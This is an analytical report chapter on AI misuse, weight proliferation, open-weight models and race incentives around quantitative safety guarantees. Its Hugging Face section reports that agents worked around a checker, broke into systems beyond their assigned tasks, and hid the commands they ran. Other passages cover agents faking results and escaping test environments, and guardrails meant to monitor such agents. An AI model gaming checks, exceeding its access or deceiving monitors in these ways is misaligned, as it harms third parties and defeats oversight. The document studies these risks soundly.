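The size of the misuse problem depends on uplift, the term researchers use for how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Test scores gave early cause for concern. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Such a score measures the model's knowledge but not whether an untrained person could use it.

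Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI helps novices solve difficult biology problems on a computer, some with time limits as long as 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked for two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Despite existing safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses.

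The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten people took the written tests, some participants had experience in evaluating language models, and everyone knew whether they had AI. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all of a fourfold difference. Zhang and colleagues also note that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials of novices planning how to acquire biological weapons. That result contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

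Laboratory work gave a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on how understudied the link between test scores and performance in physical laboratories was. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants had the leading AI models and the internet, while 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with no protocols and no equipment training beyond safety. The AI companies' safety classifiers were off, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

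Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few successes could not reveal a moderate effect in either direction. Other results favoured AI slightly:

- In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that could be due to chance.
- They finished that task about six days sooner.
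- A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped modestly or not at all, but a fourfold gain like the one on computer tasks is unlikely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

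### What honest answers would have changed

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, as saying that the AI systems would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Nobody knew at first how much these errors had affected the result.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a think tank, to re-examine the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 produced the right result, so a lack of hands-on skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

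Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that many participants had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right fragments in their final attempts, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate at the laboratory step was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original coding.

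If all 60 people had started with the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Bad advice still accounts for part of the disappointing result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They also handle poorly written prompts much better than the older models did.

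The errors accidentally protected the public, and an honest and accurate system would remove that protection. Scientist AI's designers want it to give correct probabilities and report its own uncertainty, which could keep an attacker from spending weeks on a false lead. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore not an upper limit on how much such a system would help an attacker.

A system without goals may also be less helpful to an attacker. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the *New York Times* that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A system that answers only the question it is asked would not volunteer such information, and novices are bad at knowing what to ask. Hindustan Times reports that on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored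 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices had used older models, which exaggerates the gap, but Zhang and colleagues also found that AI alone often did better than novices using it.

An attacker can get around much of this limitation by asking what to do next, as in the loop that Bengio and colleagues describe, and then no longer needs to know which technical question matters. Participants in the laboratory trial could ask such questions, but the answers were unreliable. Nobody has run the trial with a system that is both accurate and free of goals, so it is unclear whether accuracy would increase the danger more than the lack of initiative would reduce it.

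Novices may also be the wrong people to study. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. Experts already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked and are better able to notice a wrong answer. Scientist AI would not run such a design process by itself, but an expert could use its predictions to choose which designs to try.

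Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much a lack of skill protects against biological misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors base this judgement on about 60 years of combined experience, not on measurement. Experts cited by SFist say an attack would still require significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

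Greater uplift would not raise the danger proportionally, since an attacker also needs a motive and has other obstacles to overcome. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

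These figures all concern biology, where an attacker has to do physical work to use an answer. Computer code can do damage as soon as someone runs it, so the modest laboratory result is no reason to expect equally modest help with cyberattacks.

### When the operator is the attacker

A guardrail protects the public only if whoever controls the system wants dangerous requests refused. An operator with harmful aims can switch the guardrail off. The operator can also write a specification that permits the harm, and a verifier could then correctly certify that the system meets it.

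ARIA recognised this danger early. Version 1.1 of Dalrymple's programme thesis says that success in its machine-learning work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce the risk of accidents, so Dalrymple wanted that work done in secret. The thesis also identifies a substantial risk in any recipe for AI systems that certifiably obey arbitrary specifications, but it describes the risk mildly, saying that specifications might take too little account of the people they affect. It proposes developing ways for those people to deliberate over specifications. This could help a government set fair rules for a power grid, but an operator who obtained the recipe could use it without consulting anyone.

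*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem. The principal is the person or body whose intentions an AI system follows, and a system is aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer intended. Better alignment usually reduces misuse by customers, because most developers want their systems to refuse criminal requests. But if the developer is planning a crime, better alignment makes the crime easier. Unreliable AI hinders such a developer, as wrong answers hindered the novices in the laboratory, and a quantitative guarantee would remove that hindrance too.

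An early version of GPT-4 shows how much depends on the developer's choices. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful but not yet to avoid harm. When a tester named Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Guest and colleagues stress that nobody has suggested OpenAI meant to release this version. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it to the public, but a developer with other aims could have kept the earlier version for its own use.

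The most serious misuse by an operator would be a seizure of power. People who plan a coup normally need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems did that work and followed only the plotters' specification, the plotters would need far fewer people. A valid guarantee would also assure them that their systems were unlikely to disobey at the decisive moment, which they could not be sure of with human followers. A coup would not require such a guarantee, because AI systems without one might also obey.

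Scientist AI has no goals, so it would not seize power on its own, but a plotter could use it to find the plan most likely to succeed. The advantage would be greatest for someone with a strong version when everyone else had only weaker ones. Bengio and colleagues note that advances in AI could radically concentrate power. They list the desire for power as one possible reason some people pursue superintelligent agents without a strong case that the agents are safe.

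Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful, obedient AI away from malicious actors. Governments could block such actors' access to large computing clusters, and limits on publishing the most powerful models would make it harder to strip out their safeguards. They also suggest criminal penalties and making society harder to attack. A verifier cannot establish whether any of these measures are in place by examining a single AI system.

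Certificates could nevertheless restrain some operators. ARIA's earlier thesis envisages a platform on which several parties check each other's certificates to confirm that their AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. An army might, for example, have to show that its systems would refuse to act against an elected parliament. Outsiders could inspect the specification and verify the proof without taking the army's word for it. They would also need to know that the army was using the certified systems and had no others.

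## Copies, theft and developers who give no guarantee

A quantitative safety guarantee covers a whole deployment, which includes the verifier, the monitor and the backup as well as the neural network that performs the task. People who obtain the network elsewhere usually get only its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They may steal the weights, download them if a developer has published them, or retrain them for another purpose, and in each case they are likely to end up with a system that has no guarantee. An army could also show inspectors a certified system and keep a second copy with the safeguards removed. The copy would be just as capable, but the certificate would not apply to it.

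### Why a copy loses the guarantee

How much safety a copy loses depends on how the original was made safe. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA allowed for two designs. In static verification, engineers prove in advance that the network meets its specification in every situation the world model allows. In run-time verification, a fast verifier checks the network's decisions as it makes them, which helps when checking every case in advance would take too much computation. If a check fails, the system switches to a backup that performs less well but meets the specification in more situations.

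A network deployed with run-time verification may not be safe without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid controller's network proposes a dangerous command once in every 1,000 decisions, and that the verifier misses one in 10,000 of these commands. The deployed system then issues a dangerous command once in every 10 million decisions. If a thief takes only the network and runs it without the verifier, it issues one in every 1,000 decisions.

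A proof about the network itself is more likely to hold for a copy. An exact copy computes the same function, so it still meets the specification if it runs on the same grid. On a different grid, the world model may be wrong. Copies are also often inexact. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Rounding each weight to four bits cuts that to about 1.4 terabytes and makes the model cheaper to run, but the rounded network computes a slightly different function, which the old proof does not cover. To address this, Dalrymple's thesis included a stretch goal of building software that would package a network as a program, with high assurance that the program computed exactly the verified function.

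Someone who held Scientist AI's weights could deliberately change the function it computes by continuing its training with rewards for effects on the world. The arguments for its safety would no longer apply to the resulting system.

Ammann raises the same problem from the point of view of a regulator, who needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. Ammann's plan names three existing fields that might help. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone show an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Confidential computing uses special hardware that can report which program it is running, and supply-chain security tracks where software came from and whether anyone has altered it. All three could help an honest company prove to a regulator that it runs the system it certified, but a thief has no reason to offer such proof.

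### What can spread besides weights

Stolen or published weights are the quickest form of proliferation, since a recipient with enough hardware can use them at once. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that once the files are widely distributed, the original developer can do less to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Updates are especially important for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed certifying systems for short periods so that engineers could correct the world model in between, which nobody can do for copies they cannot locate.

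Methods spread too, through publications and employees who change jobs. Someone who learns them still needs chips, data and skilled staff, but can build a new system to any design. The spread of methods is also the main way guarantees could multiply, because a rival that learned how to build the verifier as well as the network could certify its own system, which no one can do from stolen weights alone.

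After a public demonstration, nobody can keep secret that something is possible. Competitors who know this still don't know how to do it, but they can see which research is worth funding. ARIA wanted this kind of knowledge to spread. Its programme originally aimed to show, in at least one narrow field, that AI with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing operations, and so convince scientists everywhere that the approach was viable.

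### ARIA's secure site

ARIA's original rules treated tools and machine learning differently. They required the modelling languages and proof checkers to be open source under permissive licences, and nobody in that part of the programme could take out a patent without pledging not to use it aggressively. Openness would speed up adoption and spare parties who wanted to check each other's certificates from negotiating over many separate proprietary rights.

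ARIA planned to house the machine-learning work in a single institution in the United Kingdom with world-class cybersecurity, where staff would sign strict non-disclosure agreements and follow rules about their devices. These measures were meant to prevent leaks of weights and even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. In the thesis, ARIA preferred trade secrets for most inventions over patents, which publish the method. A board would decide what to release, and its only mission would be to ensure that benefits to humanity substantially exceeded risks. Dalrymple wrote that, because of the danger of misuse, the results "must not proliferate irreversibly", at least at first.

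The word "irreversibly" allowed some sharing. The institution could sell access to a model on its own servers and withdraw that access later, or license a model to one of the programme's application teams. It could not publish the weights, because it would have no way to take them back.

ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed, so it never chose an institution to run the site. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the latest four or five leading models had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the institution was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough value to fund. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. ARIA moved the money, which Ammann puts at £18 million, to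 the open-source tools.

The tools may now help train the models that ARIA once planned to adapt in private. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the toolkit as a source of hard training exercises. A model can pass tests by writing code that handles only the tested cases, but this kind of shortcut is much harder with a proof checker, which accepts code only if it is correct in every case.

Publishing a proof checker seems much less risky than publishing a powerful model, and outsiders are more likely to trust a checker they can inspect. But the original reason for secrecy remains. If the abilities that worried Dalrymple emerge at AI companies by default, they could leak from there, and each company will protect them according to its own rules.

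### How far behind the open models are

Developers also give weights away. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far major open-weight models, whose weights are public, lag behind closed ones. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index to when the open weights came out. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model on 3 December, 93 days after a closed model first reached its score.

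Other estimates are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, a nonprofit that advocates open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers of open models may be preparing for the public tests, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. Closed developers also have models they have not released, so the gap to the best existing model is larger than any of these figures.

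Some people lack the hardware to run the models they download. Tom's Hardware reports that the files of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one such chip scored 23 points below the top model on Mozilla's chart. The hardware requirements are an obstacle for an individual with a home computer, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips.

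For most kinds of harm, a model only has to be good enough for the task, and one well behind the leaders can be. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 15% of tasks on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4%, according to figures in IT之家. Yet a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

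### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that cannot attach safeguards to published weights can try to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

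The removal worked, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. Moonshot had kept general coding skills, and much of hacking is understanding code. Leaving knowledge out should still be more durable than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the knowledge back has to supply it. Moonshot's licence would allow this, since it lets users modify, retrain and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The two conditions the newspaper lists apply to large businesses, which must sign an agreement with Moonshot or display the model's name.

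Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. If that frontier includes closed models, it rises whenever a closed developer releases a better one, and open models can then rise to the same level. If it includes only open models, K3.1 Pro still meets the standard, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Either way, the standard sets no limit on the probability of harm, and it resembles the comparison with doing nothing, which gives little weight to a model's contribution once another model could have made it.

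### Twenty developers

Even without theft or publication, several developers could independently build dangerous systems. Suppose twenty developers each have one system without a guarantee, and each system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If nineteen of the developers obtain guarantees that reduce their systems' risk to almost nothing, a risk of about 1% a year remains from the twentieth system.

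That would be a large improvement, but 1% a year amounts to almost 10% over a decade. Better certificates could not reduce the 1% further. If each of the nineteen still had a risk of 0.01% a year, the total would be about 1.2%, so eliminating the risk from all nineteen would lower the total by only 0.2 percentage points.

The sum assumes that the systems fail independently and are equally dangerous. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, still with invented numbers and with the certified systems' own risk set to zero.

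| Assumption | No system certified | Nineteen certified |
|---|---|---|
| Each system has a 1% risk, all independent | 18% | 1% |
| Half of each system's risk comes from one shared cause | 10% | 1% |
| All of the risk comes from one shared cause | 1% | 1% |
| One system has a 10% risk and the other nineteen 0.5% each, all independent; the riskiest stays uncertified | 18% | 10% |

If the systems share a cause of failure, they tend to fail in the same years, so the risk that at least one fails in a given year is lower before any are certified. The risk from the one uncertified system stays the same, so certifying the other nineteen reduces the total risk by less. In the extreme case, certifying them doesn't reduce it at all, because the uncertified system fails whenever the others would have.

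It looks doubtful that rival companies' AI systems fail independently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the incidents included escapes from test environments and faked results. Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Rival companies train their models in similar ways, which probably explains some of the resemblance, but similar misbehaviour does not mean the systems would cause a catastrophe at the same time.

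The assumption that all systems are equally dangerous is even weaker. In the table's last row, certifying only the riskiest system would leave a total risk of about 9%, slightly less than certifying the other nineteen would leave. The developers who volunteer for certification may well be careful ones whose systems were already among the safest, in which case the number of certificates would overstate how much risk certification had removed.

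A developer who lags behind the leaders has a weaker system, which ought to lower its risk. But if a system becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a particular weapon, a three-month lag only delays the danger by three months. If a system is dangerous only when it outmatches the systems that defenders use, one that always stays three months behind might never become dangerous. The fixed level seems the better guide for attacks that defenders can do little to stop, however good their AI is.

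Published weights also make it harder to count systems. A single open model may have thousands of operators who add different tools and remove different safeguards. If 1,000 of them each had an independent 0.01% annual risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 9.5%. The developer could not certify any of their deployments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

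In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had asked them to. METR reconstructed the main events in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. To pass a task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but all of them could install software from the same internal repository. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up a message board by creating folders in the repository's cache and using the folder names as messages.

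About 1,200 agents joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task. They believed the scoring program would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so instead of simply submitting them, they launched large joint projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check. One of these projects grew into the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and eventually involved about 700 agents. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

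OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that agents had been moving through several systems for two months. They also reached a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained credentials that exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

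METR's account covers only part of this. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

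For everyone outside OpenAI, the break-in was harm caused by other systems. The agents had no quantitative guarantee, and a certified system at another company would have had no control over them. A certified controller on Britain's power grid, for example, could have met its specification all week without affecting the break-in. A certified system could have helped only if the attackers had to get past it, as with verified software on Hugging Face's servers, or if it helped Hugging Face respond.

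Safeguards on other AI systems hindered the response to one attack. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during the attack, but their guardrails blocked the requests. The company turned to the open-weight GLM, which had no such restrictions. Defending a network involves many of the same questions as attacking one, so a certified system that refused to discuss attacks could have failed Hugging Face in the same way. Keeping every capable model closed would also disadvantage defenders.

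### Guardrails on other developers' agents

Only a safeguard working inside OpenAI could have prevented the attack itself. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that nobody build generally capable agents yet, but if society goes ahead, they want Scientist AI to be a safeguard of this kind, checking the actions that other developers' agents propose. Since the guardrail is a separate system, a developer could add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent.

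In the Hugging Face case, a rule against entering another company's computers without permission would have been easy to state, and the agents' own reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds. But a world model that treated the agents as isolated, as OpenAI intended them to be, would have been wrong about the message board. A guardrail using that model might have approved many small steps without connecting them to a joint plan. Agents also found a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and METR found some such deception in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The guardrail would therefore have had to check the commands that the computer actually ran, because the transcripts could show different ones.

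The filter would also have had to run during a hacking test, where the assigned task was to attack software. Blocking every attack would have made the test useless, and allowing attacks only on the assigned target would have required a precise list of the test's computers.

Scientist AI might be better at this than the AI that METR used. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that its AI analysis, which relied on models similar to those in the incident, was often "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. Scientist AI's training is supposed to make it treat such explanations as evidence about an agent, not as facts. No one has yet tested it against hundreds of agents that are trying to mislead it.

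Even a guardrail that worked would protect only against agents whose developers installed it. In the earlier example, twenty systems each carry an independent risk of 1%. If sixteen of their developers adopted a guardrail that removed nine-tenths of that risk, the total risk would fall from 18% to about 5.5%. Making the guardrail perfect would lower the total to 3.9%, while persuading the other four developers to adopt the imperfect version would lower it to 2%. At this stage, wider adoption would therefore reduce the risk more than better technology. But if all twenty systems used the same guardrail, a single flaw could expose them all at once, and their risks would again not be independent.

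Some of the four might adopt the guardrail if it were cheap and did not slow their agents down much. Others would not want it even then. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some people may deliberately release an AI that works to preserve itself, for profit, out of malice, or because they want superintelligent machines to replace humanity. Someone who runs an agent from downloaded weights can also leave out the guardrail, because it is a separate program.

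A company that receives requests from agents could run the guardrail itself, whoever built the agents. Hugging Face might have blocked some of the attack this way without OpenAI's cooperation. But it would have seen only the requests that reached its servers, not the messages in which the agents planned them.

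## Competitive pressure to skip the guarantee

Some developers would leave out a guardrail simply because it costs money and slows their agents down. A system's safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from building it safely. A developer with a high safety tax may lose customers and investors to rivals with none, and more of the world's AI would then come from developers who skipped the safety work.

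### Who pays the safety tax

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that developers have a reason to disregard any costly safety measure, but they expect some kinds of guarantee to be cheaper in the long run. A developer presumably has to pay for rigorous testing again with every new system, and can save money each time by cutting corners. With guarantees, once researchers have good specifications and verification methods that work at scale, checking each further system should cost much less, so the initial expense would be spread over many systems.

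Suppose the specifications, world model and verifier cost £500 million to develop, and certifying each system then costs £2 million. If thorough testing costs £12 million per system, certification becomes cheaper overall after the fiftieth system.

The argument is sound, but it leaves much of the tax in place. The first developer to certify a system would pay £502 million, while rivals who could use its published tools would pay £2 million each, so every company has a reason to wait for another to go first. Public money can solve this, and ARIA's open-source toolkit is an attempt to do so. A second problem is that a less careful rival may spend only £1 million on testing, and certification would always be more expensive than that, however many systems share the cost.

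Some of the work behind a safety guarantee has to be redone for new systems or continually updated. A specification for grid frequency is no use in a hospital, and a world model that includes human behaviour needs constant correction. Any performance lost to the guarantee is lost again in each new system, for as long as it runs. A grid controller's extra reserve costs money every hour, and a guardrail that blocks useful answers blocks them for every customer.

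In some markets, offering a safety guarantee may be a competitive advantage. Britain's grid operators already insist on them, so a developer without one could not sell to them. Dalrymple's programme thesis for ARIA targets business-critical uses like this, where reliability is key, and contrasts them with entertainment, media, advertising and sales. Competition may favour guarantees where the buyer would suffer from a failure, but the pressure to skip them is greatest where the harm would fall on other people.

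Competition can also reward a cheap guarantee. Guest and colleagues warn of safety-washing, where developers do work that makes them look safe but does little to reduce risk. A quantitative guarantee is well suited to this because a company can cut costs by choosing a narrow specification or a simple world model and still truthfully advertise a proof. Customers would have to read the specification to notice the difference.

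### The dangerous valley

Partial safety can be worse than none. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. The valley exists because a developer gets much of the benefit of a release and bears only part of the damage if it goes wrong.

Suppose a release would earn the developer £1 billion and be worth £2 billion to society, including that profit. A catastrophe would cost the developer £10 billion, which is everything it owns, and cost society £200 billion. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%.

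| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Does it release? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −£0.5 billion | No | Zero |
| 8% | £0.2 billion | Yes | −£14 billion |
| 2% | £0.8 billion | Yes | −£2 billion |
| 0.5% | £0.95 billion | Yes | £1 billion |

Cutting the risk from 15% to 8% would leave society £14 billion worse off, because the developer would now release the system. Cutting it further, to 0.5%, would more than reverse that loss, but the developer has much less reason than society to pay for the work. The further cut is worth £0.75 billion to the developer and £15 billion to society as a whole.

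A rival makes the valley wider. If the developer would also lose £1 billion of existing business by holding back, it does better to release at any risk below 20%, so it also sells the system with a 15% risk.

Guest and colleagues assume that the developer knows the risk reasonably accurately, and note that a developer who misjudges it could enter the valley without realizing it. They add that the same problem arises earlier, when a company decides whether to start or continue training, because a capable model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

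In principle, a quantitative guarantee keeps systems out of the valley. If the specification used society's limit of 1%, a system with an 8% risk would fail. But the verifier could only withhold a certificate. The developer, having learned that the risk was 8% rather than the 15% it had feared, could still release the system uncertified.

One remedy that Guest and colleagues list, a "windfall clause", changes the developer's incentives directly. The developer promises to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If the developer in the example had to give away half of its £1 billion, and no rival threatened its existing business, it would release only at risks below 5%. The clause would therefore shrink the valley but not close it. Other remedies, such as licences, give someone else the power to stop the release.

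### ARIA's two-player game

Dalrymple's thesis includes a small mathematical model of the race between developers. Two players, such as rival companies or countries, each choose a safe path or a mainstream one. A player on the safe path uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the end of the acute risk period, when no one can any longer release an AI that causes a global catastrophe. A player on the mainstream path accepts no such restriction.

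The appendix to the thesis sets out the assumptions:

- A mainstream system causes an accident with probability pM = 50%, and a safe one with probability pS = 0.6%. After an accident, both players have nothing.
- Winning the race with a mainstream system that causes no accident is worth 1, and the loser then keeps b = 0.1.
- A player who wins on the safe path shares the benefits, so the loser keeps at least 99% of what the winner gets.
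- If both players choose the same path, each wins half the time. A player who chooses the safe path against a mainstream rival wins 5% of the time.

Winning on the safe path is worth less than 1, because the player gives up revenue while the restrictions last. Let a be the share of unconstrained AI's value that the safe path keeps, T the number of restricted years, and a0 the share of normal returns earned during them. Money that arrives later is worth less today. Dalrymple discounts it at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate at the time of writing, so £1 next year is worth g = 1/1.0533 pounds now. Adding up the discounted returns over all future years gives:

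a = g^T + a0(1 − g^T)

The first term is the full value of the years after the restrictions end, and the second is the reduced value of the years before that. In Dalrymple's most hopeful case, the restrictions last 10 years and the safe path earns 16.9% of normal returns until then. Since g^10 is about 0.595, a is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66%.

The four payoffs follow from these figures:

- **Both safe.** Each player gets about 0.66, less a little for the 0.6% chance of an accident and for the loser's slightly smaller share. The result still rounds to 0.66.
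- **Both mainstream.** A player gets 1 or 0.1 with equal chances, an average of 0.55, and half the time an accident destroys it. That leaves 0.28.
- **Mainstream against a safe rival.** The player wins without an accident 47.5% of the time, and 5% of the time shares in the rival's safe victory, for a total of 0.51.
- **Safe against a mainstream rival.** A 5% chance of winning is worth 0.03. Losing to a rival whose system causes no accident adds 0.05, for a total of 0.08.

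| Payoff to a player | Rival is safe | Rival is mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player is mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival is safe, a player does better being safe (0.66) than racing (0.51). If the rival races, a player does better racing (0.28) than being safe (0.08). It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to be safe, and also for both to race, because in either case neither player can gain by switching alone.

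### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Other values of *a* produce different games. In a deadlock, each player does better to race whatever the other does, and both prefer a race to mutual safety, so neither would gain from an agreement to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player also does better to race whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, mutual safety is the best outcome for both, but each would rather race than be the only one holding back. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

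The LessWrong forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates the second game with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them first can take 2 from its opponent. Whatever the opponent does, a country's payoff is 1 higher if it builds, so both build and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had.

Two conditions determine which game ARIA's players are in. If the loser's 1% is ignored, mutual safety is stable when a(1 − pS) is at least 1 − pM. The 5% chance of winning from behind cancels out. Mutual safety is better than a mutual race when a(1 − pS) is greater than (1 − pM)(1 + b)/2. With Dalrymple's accident rates, the first condition holds when a is at least about 50%, and the second when a is above about 28%. The players are in a deadlock below 28%, a prisoner's dilemma between 28% and 50%, and a stag hunt above 50%.

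The thesis marks three points on a chart: the safe path as people see it now, as they would see it after a successful programme, and as it would actually be by then. Dalrymple's theory of change calls for a safe path that takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. The table's third row adds a fourth point, for a programme that only just reached those limits.

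| Case | T | a0 | a | Both safe | Racing against a safe rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 years | 3% | 23% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| Perception after success | 13 years | 6% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| Targets only just met | 15 years | 5% | 49% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Reality after success | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

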